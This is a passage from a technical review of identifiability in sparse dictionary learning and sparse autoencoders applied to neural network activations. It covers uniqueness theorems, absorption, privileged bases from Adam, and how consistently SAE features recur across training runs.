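The spark can also be misleading when the data contain noise. For example, if 180 atoms are spaced one degree apart in the plane, no two are parallel, so the spark is still 3 and every one-atom code is the unique sparsest. But neighbouring atoms are only 0.017 apart, so an error of half that size is enough to make them indistinguishable.

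The restricted isometry property includes a margin against such errors. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with at most s non-zero entries, where δ is between 0 and 1. To compare two codes with k atoms each, take s = 2k. If both reproduce x to within ε, their difference z has at most 2k non-zero entries and ‖Wz‖ is at most 2ε. The codes can therefore differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), which is zero when there is no error. For pairs of atoms, δ equals the coherence. The limit is 2.8ε for the three-atom dictionary and 162ε for the 180 atoms.

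Checking this property for a dictionary means checking every combination of s atoms. With 1,000 atoms and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore checks only combinations that occur in the data. It also proves that code ambiguity can affect sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder computes the codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses all the atoms can be replaced by an equally accurate encoder that activates different atoms on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same atoms but use different ones to represent the same input.

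### Finding the sparsest code

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, even when that code is unique, so practitioners mostly use one of two shortcuts. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that most reduces the remaining error, refits the amounts of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats until the error is small enough. Basis pursuit minimises the L1 norm among the codes that reproduce the data point exactly, which is a linear programme. Both methods are guaranteed to find the sparsest code if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms.

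Bruckstein and colleagues tested the two methods on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, with 100 random codes for each number of atoms. The coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only codes with a single atom, but both methods recovered codes with up to 26 atoms. Matching pursuit did somewhat better than basis pursuit. The sparsest code is unique up to 50 atoms, so the data determined some codes that the algorithms could not reliably find.

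### Learning the dictionary as well

When W is also unknown, the analyst has to fix the number of atoms m. Otherwise each data point could be its own atom, and every code would have a single non-zero entry.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) begins with the case where each data point uses only one atom. Suppose no two of the m atoms are parallel, and each generates one data point. If another dictionary of m atoms can also represent each data point with one atom, then every data point is a multiple of a new atom. No two data points can be multiples of the same new atom, because they would then be parallel. The new atoms are therefore the same as the old ones, up to order and scale.

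If each data point combines two atoms, all the data points that use the same two lie in a plane through the origin. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 and the plane of atoms 1 and 3 meet in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. An analyst who can identify the planes can therefore find the atoms. Any two data points lie in some plane through the origin, so the analyst needs at least three to identify a plane. Three data points that don't all combine the same two atoms would share a plane only by coincidence. With k atoms per data point, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, and the analyst needs k + 1 data points in each.

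Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this idea into a theorem. As Hillar and Sommer summarise it, the dictionary's spark must exceed 2k, every code must use exactly k atoms, and every combination of k atoms must occur in at least k + 1 data points. Those data points must span the subspace spanned by those k atoms, and no k + 1 data points from different combinations may lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The factorisation is then unique up to order and scale, but only among factorisations that meet the same conditions.

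Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on alternative dictionaries. They showed that if the true dictionary has a spark above 2k and the coefficients are random, k + 1 data points for each combination of k atoms are enough for uniqueness with probability one. Any dictionary with m atoms that reproduces the data using at most k atoms per data point must then match the true one, up to the order and scale of the atoms. They also constructed a single set of codes that works for every true dictionary with a spark above 2k, but it requires many more data points.

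These theorems are hard to apply because there are so many combinations of atoms. With 200 atoms and k + 1 data points per combination, the total is about 5.3 million data points when each uses three atoms, and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ when each uses ten. These totals are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that much less data seemed to be enough in experiments. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, add that the theory of Aharon and colleagues is not robust to data points that are not sparse, and that its algorithms also have to search through combinations.

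One experiment used small patches of natural photographs. Atoms learned from complete patches look like short stripes at various angles. When a random matrix first compressed the patches to half their dimensions, the learned atoms looked like noise, but the codes were the same as before, up to order and scale. Correlating these codes with the original patches recovered the striped atoms. A dictionary can therefore be correct for the data it describes even if its atoms look meaningless.

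### Fewer data points for complete dictionaries

A complete dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, and its atoms are linearly independent. W is therefore invertible, so each data point has exactly one code for a given W, and only the freedom in Q remains. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) show in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that recovering such a dictionary takes far fewer data points when the codes are random.

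In their model, each atom is independently active in each data point with probability θ, and the amounts are random with a symmetric distribution. With θ = 0.1 and 1,000 data points, each row of H has about 100 non-zero entries. Two rows overlap in about ten places, so a blend of them has about 190 non-zero entries, or slightly fewer if some amounts cancel. Blending more rows produces still more. The true rows are therefore the sparsest an analyst could form, and any Q that mixes them makes the codes less sparse. Thurstone's simple structure relied on the same preference for zeros.

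| Result | Dictionary | Codes | Sufficient number of data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Spark above 2k, also for rivals | Exactly k atoms, every combination, also for rivals | (k + 1) × number of combinations |
| Hillar and Sommer, random amounts | One dictionary with spark above 2k | k atoms, every combination | (k + 1) × number of combinations |
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | Every dictionary with spark above 2k | k atoms, specially constructed | k × (number of combinations)² |
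| Spielman and colleagues | Complete | Random, each atom active with a small enough probability | A constant × n log n |

For n = 100, n log n is about 460, but the constant factor is not stated. The number of data points needed cannot be much lower when each one uses only a few atoms, because every atom has to occur at least once. The theorem holds with high probability, and it compares the true dictionary only with alternatives whose most-used atom occurs in no more data points than the most-used true atom.

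Finding the factors requires stronger conditions than uniqueness does. Spielman and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for sparse linear combinations of the rows of X by solving a series of linear programmes with L1 objectives. They prove that it works if each data point uses at most about √n atoms and there are about n² log² n data points. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that means ten atoms and 212,000 data points. The uniqueness theorem allows each data point to use a fixed fraction of the atoms, but algorithms of this type fail with high probability once each data point uses somewhat more than √n atoms. They would therefore miss the unique sparsest factorisation of some data sets.

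### Atoms that always occur together

All these theorems need variety in the combinations. Suppose two atoms w₁ and w₂ always occur in the same proportion, with c units of the second for each unit of the first. Their contribution to a data point is

h₁w₁ + (ch₁)w₂ = h₁(w₁ + cw₂).

If two atoms w₁ and w₂ always occur in the same proportion, with c units of w₂ for each unit of w₁, only the sum w₁ + cw₂ affects the data. Any other pair of vectors with the same sum would fit equally well, and more data in the same proportion would not distinguish them. A sparsity penalty makes the problem worse because it is lower when a single atom represents the sum. For example, if a dictionary has atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the outer two always occur in equal amounts, every data point those two produce lies at 60 degrees and looks like a multiple of the middle atom.

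If the two atoms always occur together but in varying proportions, the data points fill part of a plane. The analyst can identify the plane, but if the codes may be negative, any two linearly independent vectors in it reproduce the data. This is the same freedom in choosing Q, limited to these two atoms.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares a dictionary of atoms to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day could describe the view with one word, "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" would cover the same views, but would describe the lone tree with one word instead of two.

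Suppose each view shows a tree, a sidewalk, or equal amounts of both. The number of single-object views an analyst needs to make "tree" and "sidewalk" the only atoms depends on the constraints. With two atoms and codes that may be negative, the sparsest dictionary gives one atom to each of the two most common kinds of view and describes the third as a combination. If most views contain both objects, one atom will therefore be "sidewalktree". If the codes cannot be negative, one view of each object alone is enough to make "tree" and "sidewalk" the atoms of the sparsest exact fit. With three atoms, the sparsest dictionary has one for each kind of view, however common the single-object views are.

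The theorems require features to combine more freely than real features usually do. Aharon and colleagues and Hillar and Sommer require every combination of k atoms to occur, even those that may make no sense. Nelson and colleagues need less variety for their result on sparse autoencoders, though any two atoms must still sometimes occur separately. Peng and colleagues also require every combination, and they extend the comparison to dictionaries of different sizes.

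### Global and local guarantees

Minimising the L1 norm of the codes is a convex problem when the dictionary is known. As in NMF, the problem is no longer convex when the dictionary must also be learned. Gribonval and Schnass therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A global guarantee means that the true dictionary is the only optimal solution, up to the order and sign of its atoms. A local guarantee means only that no slightly different dictionary gives codes with a lower total L1 norm. An algorithm that starts close enough to the true dictionary will then find it, but one that starts elsewhere may reach a different dictionary.

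Gribonval and Schnass prove a local guarantee for complete dictionaries with low coherence. The required number of data points grows only as m log m, and many of the points can use most of the atoms. They also tested the global question in the plane, with two atoms and 1,000 data points. Each atom was active with probability 0.7, so about half the data points used both. The L1 total had minima only at the true dictionary and its reordered copy. In further simulations, errors were rare when the coherence was less than one minus the probability that an atom was active. They could plot the L1 total across all dictionaries only because two angles describe a dictionary of this size, and the plot does not show what happens with hundreds of atoms.

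Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* also gives local results for overcomplete dictionaries, using the criterion behind K-SVD, a popular dictionary-learning algorithm. The results require the atoms to form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions evenly, as the three atoms in the plane do.

These results assume that a true dictionary generated the data at random. Dorrell instead gives conditions that must hold at any local optimum of the L1 objective with non-negative codes, whatever the data. One condition is that two atoms with similar directions cannot both remain in the dictionary if every data point uses at least one of them. Strongly correlated atoms can meet these conditions if each still takes its lowest and highest values while the other is inactive. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient,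 so a dictionary that violates them can be rejected, but one that meets them may still be wrong. Dorrell also cites a global guarantee by Hu and Huang (2023) that makes no assumptions about how the data arose, but it applies to a new formulation of the problem and need not hold for the usual L1 objective.

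## Factorising the activations of a neural network

The entries of an activation matrix X depend on a choice of axes, which the network's behaviour may not determine.

### Changes of basis that the next weights undo

Suppose a layer turns its input z into the activations x = Bz, and the rest of the network reads x only through a matrix A. It then receives ABz. For any invertible matrix Q,

AB = (AQ)(Q⁻¹B),

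so a network with weights AQ and Q⁻¹B has the same outputs, although its activations are Q⁻¹x instead of x. This is the ambiguity of WH again, with two weight matrices in place of topics and amounts. A single coordinate of x therefore need not mean anything.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the two results differ, the next weights cannot in general undo a rotation made before the ReLU. The only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive numbers. These are the same as the trivial ambiguities of NMF.

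A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each token called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it through linear maps, so in theory the residual stream has no preferred axes. The activations of the units that apply a nonlinearity inside a layer do have preferred axes.

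### Preferred axes in trained transformers

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be up to twenty times larger than all the others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. If the axes were arbitrary, a large component would be spread over all 1,280 coordinates, and the entries of a token's vector would look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, with a kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

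Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the heavy tails. Many transformers multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists this as one of the things that tie the residual stream to its axes. But the heavy tails persisted when they replaced these gains with a single gain shared by all coordinates. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished model hardly changed its predictions. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned just as well, and the heavy tails appeared only in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations.

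This left the optimiser, Adam, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so it treats the coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved this. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the preferred axes disappeared when its author trained a 12-million-parameter model with stochastic gradient descent instead.

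Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains how the result of training can depend on the basis of the starting weights, even in a model whose output depends on two weight matrices only through their product. If the starting weights are rotated, gradient descent follows the same path in rotated form, so the product is the same at every step as it would be without the rotation. Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation, so the product stays the same only if the rotation just reorders coordinates or flips their signs. The scores in a transformer's attention heads depend on such a product. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside these heads. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first update, and by the end of training their products were 56% apart.

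An optimiser can therefore select a solution even when the objective has no penalty term. Singh also had nine optimisers reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fitted the measurements almost perfectly. The four that respect rotations had relative errors of at most 0.313, while the five that treat coordinates separately had errors of at least 0.337. Another method that respects rotations, designed by Singh, had an error of 0.61, so this property does not guarantee a good answer.

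*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after certain rotations of the parameters. But in experiments by Elhage and colleagues, rotating the activations did no harm.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared language models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit of one model with the unit of another whose activity correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on other sentences. The average correlation was 0.27. Randomly rotating one model's axes lowered this to 0.25, and the drop occurred in all twelve pairs of models. Axes optimised for the comparison did much better than the original ones. The original axes are therefore not arbitrary, but reading one coordinate at a time recovers only slightly more than reading random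 directions.

Rotating the axes does not affect some factorisation methods. If we rotate X, we can rotate the atoms in W with it and keep the same codes, squared error and sparsity. Rotation can affect NMF, because it can make entries of X or W negative. Stretching the axes affects both kinds of method. We could double one coordinate of x and halve the weights that multiply it without changing what the network of matrices A and B computes. Errors in that coordinate would then contribute four times as much to the squared error, so another dictionary might fit best.

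### Linear representation and superposition

The usual reason for factorising activations is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept by a direction in its activations. Writing fᵢ for the strength of true feature i and wᵢ for its direction, an activation vector is then

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

Under the superposition hypothesis, the network also has more true features than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the idea precise by also requiring that a specified kind of decoder can recover each feature.

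The smallest example stores two features, both usually zero and never negative, in one dimension as x = f₁ − f₂. When only f₁ is active, ReLU(x) returns f₁ exactly, and when only f₂ is active, ReLU(−x) returns f₂. Errors occur only when both are active, which becomes very rare as the features become sparser. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear decoder can explain only half the variance of each, however sparse they are.

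Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are weak evidence of superposition, though researchers often cite them as a sign of it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of orthogonal features, whose directions don't overlap, also produces such neurons. The success of sparse dictionaries is weak evidence too, since the method describes any data as sparse combinations of atoms. Dorrell considers it unclear whether either hypothesis describes how networks represent information.

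### NMF and semi-NMF

Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so NMF can be applied to them directly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) used NMF to sort the neurons of an image network into a few groups. The uniqueness theorems for NMF apply here as well, and they require W to contain enough zeros. NMF can't be applied to the residual stream because it has negative entries.

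Semi-NMF requires only H to be non-negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied it in 2025 to units inside the layers of language models, with a preference for sparse parts, and obtained parts that combine a few neurons active on the same inputs. Without that preference or some other criterion, many factorisations fit the data equally well, because the data need only lie in the cone formed by the atoms, and any wider cone with the same number of atoms also contains them.

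### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns W together with a rule for computing the codes. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix E, adds a vector c and applies ReLU. Its decoder adds up the atoms and a fixed vector b:

h = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Wh + b.

Training minimises the average over all inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ(h₁ + … + hₘ), with every atom at unit length.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were doing the same with models of billions of parameters.

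We can see what each part of the objective contributes with an example in which two true features, at 0 and 90 degrees, generate the data points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The SAE has two atoms, and b is fixed at zero.

| Directions of the atoms | Codes for an exact fit | Sum of codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | Non-negative | 4 |
| −10° and 100° | Non-negative | 4.93 |
| 10° and 80° | Some negative | Not allowed |

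Squared error alone rules out none of the three pairs. Non-negativity rules out the third, because the cone of its atoms is too narrow to contain the data. It also fixes the sign of each atom, so a concept and its opposite need separate atoms. The L1 penalty is lower when the atoms are close to the data, so it selects the first pair over the second. Fixing the atoms at unit length makes the penalties comparable.

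L1 also causes shrinkage, which means that every amount in the code comes out too small. If an atom points exactly along x − b, which has length ℓ, the best code minimises (ℓ − h)² + 2λh, which gives h = ℓ − λ instead of ℓ. A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty and keeping only the K largest entries of the code. But with K = 2 it cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table, because both pairs fit exactly with at most two atoms per data point.

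The encoder imposes a further limit because it applies only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, while finding the best sparse code can require a long search. Dorrell shows that the encoder can compute the optimal codes if the atoms are orthogonal, but the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal.

### Dorrell's condition for two atoms

Dorrell's conditions for a local optimum of the L1 objective leave out the encoder. For two atoms, they reduce to a simple inequality. Let θ be the angle between them and h̄₂ the average of h₂ over all inputs. Among the inputs on which atom 1 is inactive, let m be the smallest value of h₂ and M the largest. A local optimum must satisfy

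m/h̄₂ ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ M/h̄₂,

and the same with the atoms exchanged.

We can derive the upper limit by changing the factors without changing the fit. For a small positive ε, subtract εh₂ from h₁ and add εw₁ to w₂:

(h₁ − εh₂)w₁ + h₂(w₂ + εw₁) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂.

Where atom 1 was inactive, its code may now be as low as −εM. To make it non-negative again, add εM to the code of atom 1 on every input and subtract εMw₁ from b. The average code of atom 1 has then changed by ε(M − h̄₂). Atom 2 is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, and restoring its unit length raises its average code by εh̄₂ cos θ. In total, the average sum of codes changes by

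ε(M − h̄₂ + h̄₂ cos θ).

This cannot be negative at a local optimum, which gives the upper limit. The opposite change gives the lower limit. Dorrell's full condition also covers inexact fits and treats all the atoms together.

Atoms that vary independently pass this test easily. If atom 2 is active on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength and sometimes without atom 1, then M/h̄₂ is 100, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2.

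### Absorption

Let atom 1 stand for "dog" and atom 2 for "labrador". All labradors are dogs, so atom 2 is never active when atom 1 is inactive, and M is zero. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ to be zero, so the two atoms must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador", both active on every labrador, is therefore never optimal.

Suppose 100 inputs mention a dog, 20 of them a labrador, and the two true features have orthogonal directions of length 1. One exact factorisation has a "dog" atom active on all 100 inputs and a "labrador" atom active on 20, so the codes add up to 120. Another, also exact, has the "dog" atom active only on the 80 inputs without a labrador, and a single atom for "dog" and "labrador" together active on the other 20. The sum of the two directions has length 1.41, so if atoms have length 1, the combined atom needs a code of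 1.41 on each of those 20 inputs, and the codes add up to 80 + 28.3 = 108.3.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*. In one example, an atom for words beginning with S was not active on the word "short", which had its own atom. The penalty would produce such a gap even if the network represented both features perfectly, so a researcher might mistake the gap for a fact about the network.

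The problem remains if the dictionary leaves out "labrador". Dorrell derives a similar condition for directions the dictionary does not represent, and it implies that the "dog" atom must tilt towards "labrador", even if the true directions are orthogonal.

### Dense opposite pairs

SAEs also learn some atoms that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that these often come in pairs with opposite directions, and that the pairs disappear when codes are allowed to be negative. Dorrell explains the pairs using data that vary along a single line.

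Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. With b at 0, one atom is enough and the five codes add up to 10. With b at 2, the SAE needs one atom for larger values and another, pointing the opposite way, for smaller ones, but the codes add up to only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. In general, the codes add up to the sum of the distances from b, which is smallest when b is the median. If the quantity has its lowest value more than half the time, the median is that value and one atom is enough. Otherwise two are better, and neither is active more than half the time, which agrees with the measurements. The split into two atoms results from non-negativity, though the quantity itself may well be real.

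### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from the same kind of web text as the training data. The 3,700 atoms active on more than 0.5% of these tokens form 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

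The condition failed for the same SAE on data it was not trained on. Activations from layer 4 produced 146 violations, those from layer 6 produced 22, and those from layers 7 and 9 produced none. French and German text and computer code also produced violations. For instance, an atom that responds to foreign words in English text is active so often on French text that some atoms for grammar are active only when it is.

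Passing the test is weak evidence that the atoms are right. A pair can pass because of a single token on which "labrador" is active without "dog". An SAE that has absorbed "labrador" also passes, because its two atoms are never active together.

### The wrong level of sparsity

Absorption occurs even with the best possible penalty strength, and a poor choice causes further errors. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs mix correlated features when too few atoms are active per input, and that too many active atoms also lead to mixed features.

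If K is too small, a TopK SAE can achieve a lower error with the wrong atoms than with the true ones. Suppose 40 data points contain only feature A, at (1, 0), 40 contain only feature B, at (0, 1), and 20 contain both, at (1, 1). An SAE with two atoms and K = 2 can fit all of them exactly with the true directions. With K = 1, it must represent each of the 20 mixed points with a single atom, so the true directions give a total squared error of 20. Tilting the atom for A by 22.5 degrees towards B, and using it for the mixed points too, reduces the error to 11.7.

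If K is too high, the data may not determine the atoms. For example, if every point contained only A or only B, an SAE with K = 2 could use atoms at −10 and 100 degrees and still fit perfectly. Reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake, since raising K cannot increase the best possible error.

### Do SAEs recover known features?

Two theoretical papers give conditions under which SAEs find the true features. As Dorrell summarises them, Cui and colleagues (2026) assume that the features are extremely sparse and that no two directions have a positive inner product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy the second condition, as the axes and their opposites do. Tang and colleagues (2025) study an approximation to the loss that is accurate when the features are sparse enough, and show that only the true features minimise it. Neither result shows that training will reach the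 minimum when features are as dense and overlapping as a language model's may be.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested recovery on artificial data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions, twice as many as the result of Cui and colleagues allows. The features had random directions, and each was active in one data point out of 32, so about eight were active at a time. In some tests, certain features occurred only with a "parent" feature, as "labrador" does with "dog". Plascencia counted a dictionary as recovered if every true feature had its own atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.95.

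None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary. These are averages over twenty runs each, with half the possible parent–child pairs linked in this way:

| λ | Atoms | Median cosine with the closest atom | True features matched | Density of codes, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% | 13 times |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.1% | 13 times |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.5% | 19 times |
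| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% | 20 times |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 10 times |

For comparison, 256 random atoms would give a median cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the true directions. Alignment depended on the penalty strength and was best at λ = 0.003, but no value came close to recovering the dictionary. Doubling the training made almost no difference. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs on small batches of data, as is usual in practice, over a wider range of settings. None recovered the dictionary, and the best setting matched 4.6% of the features.

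The SAEs also did not reach the optimum that theory predicts for a parent and child alone, in which one atom represents the parent and another represents the two together. No atom in any run met Plascencia's criterion for such a merger. Linking the features hardly affected the results, so hierarchy cannot be the main reason for the failure.

The encoder may be why the SAE failed to learn well-aligned atoms. In 64 dimensions, a random dictionary makes every code with up to 32 atoms the unique sparsest one, so the data determine the codes if the true dictionary is known. But a simple readout along the true directions would still fail. By a rough calculation, interference from other features has a standard deviation of 0.54, while an active feature has a strength between 1 and 2. About eight inactive features would therefore appear to have a strength above 1 in each data point, as many as are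 really active. Plascencia leaves the cause open, listing the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample and the course of training as possibilities. The experiment used only one random dictionary and the basic type of SAE. Earlier studies with artificial data found that SAEs do learn well-aligned atoms under more favourable conditions.

In every setting, the final losses of the twenty runs agreed to three decimal places, and the reconstructions were nearly perfect. An analyst who didn't know the true features would have had no reason to suspect from these figures that almost all of those features were missing.

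## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Because the data were artificial, Plascencia could tell that almost all the true features were missing. For a language model, nobody has a list of true features to check against. Researchers instead train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed, and count how many atoms appear in more than one run. If the data and the objective determined the dictionary, and training always found it, every run would learn the same atoms, apart from their order.

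### Matching the atoms of two runs

Atom 5 of one run may correspond to atom 9,000 of another, so the analyst has to match atoms before comparing the runs, usually by cosine similarity. The best-match rule pairs each atom of run A with the most similar atom of run B, so several atoms of run A may share a match. One-to-one matching rules out shared matches, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity.

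Suppose run A has atoms at 0, 10 and 90 degrees in the plane, and run B has atoms at 5, 60 and 100 degrees. The best-match rule pairs A's atoms at 0 and 10 degrees with B's atom at 5 degrees. One-to-one matching instead pairs A's atom at 10 degrees with B's atom at 60 degrees.

| Rule | Atoms of run A with a cosine above 0.7 | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| One-to-one | 2 of 3 | 0.87 |

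The choice of matching rule matters less for large dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that both rules matched essentially the same share of atoms.

Most studies count two atoms as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Matches this close are very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given atom has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also checked this on trained dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles among its own atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other, and found that no pair reached 0.7.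 Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since about half the squared length of each lies outside the direction of the other.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, which matches the encoder's directions as well as the atoms. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cosine requirement can greatly reduce the number of shared features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B. For the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the two matchings gave 67% of atoms the same partner in the SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% also met the cosine requirement. For the SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 29% met both conditions, although its reconstructions were already very close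 in quality to those of the 500-million-token SAE.

Some measures, including those in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), compare atoms using the absolute value of the cosine. They therefore count an atom and its exact opposite as a match, even though an SAE with non-negative codes would use the two for different inputs.

Dead atoms, which are never active, lower the share of atoms that match across runs because they rarely have a counterpart in another run. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on Pythia-70M, a small language model. With K = 64, 64% of the atoms had a match in both other runs. With K = 256, only 3.4% did, but 69% of the atoms were dead. About 16% of the live atoms had a match, so dead atoms explain only part of the drop.

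SAEs that start from the same seed can learn more similar features. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this contributed to an earlier finding that features match between neighbouring layers. Their own runs, like those of Lim and colleagues, used different starting weights but the same data order. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably makes features easier to match, so runs that also differ in data order may agree less.

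### The same atoms with different codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that two runs can learn identical atoms and still use different ones for the same input. Comparing the atoms would then give a perfect score, but anyone who interpreted them from the inputs on which they are active would describe them differently in the two runs.

Matching the encoders is only a partial check, because an atom's activity in a TopK SAE also depends on which other atoms compete with it. Lim and colleagues therefore compared the codes directly, by correlating the activations of matched atoms on the same text. They included only atoms with a match in both other runs. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest atom. Most of the stable atoms in these runs therefore had similar codes too. However, correlation ignores differences in scale, and it does not show whether the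 atoms have the same effect on the model's output.

### Shared features in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on 8 billion tokens of activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 atoms each shared only 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, bringing the total to nine. About 35% of a typical run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features are therefore much harder to reproduce than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

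Many of the features without a counterpart, called orphans, still had good explanations. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

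Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima. Exact ties between dictionaries could also cause it, and comparing the atoms alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### A more favourable result for TopK

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is attainable. They use one-to-one matching and report the mean absolute cosine,

(1/m) maxπ Σᵢ |cos(wᵢ, w′π(i))|,

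where wᵢ and w′ᵢ are the atoms of the two runs, m is their number and π is the assignment. TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80.

The runs did not necessarily share 80% of their features. In one comparison, 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58, so at most 83% could pass a threshold of 0.7. Also requiring the encoders to match could only lower that share.

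Song and colleagues also used the residual stream, where Paulo and Belrose used an MLP, and half as many atoms for the same model. They tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest consistency across three runs. Their score of 0.80 is therefore closer to the best that those settings could achieve than to what a researcher would get after tuning for reconstruction.

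The two papers differ on which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features across training runs than TopK SAEs did. TopK SAEs scored higher in tests by Song and colleagues, but there the L1 SAEs had many rarely active atoms, which lowered their average score. How a study treats such atoms can therefore affect which method appears more stable.

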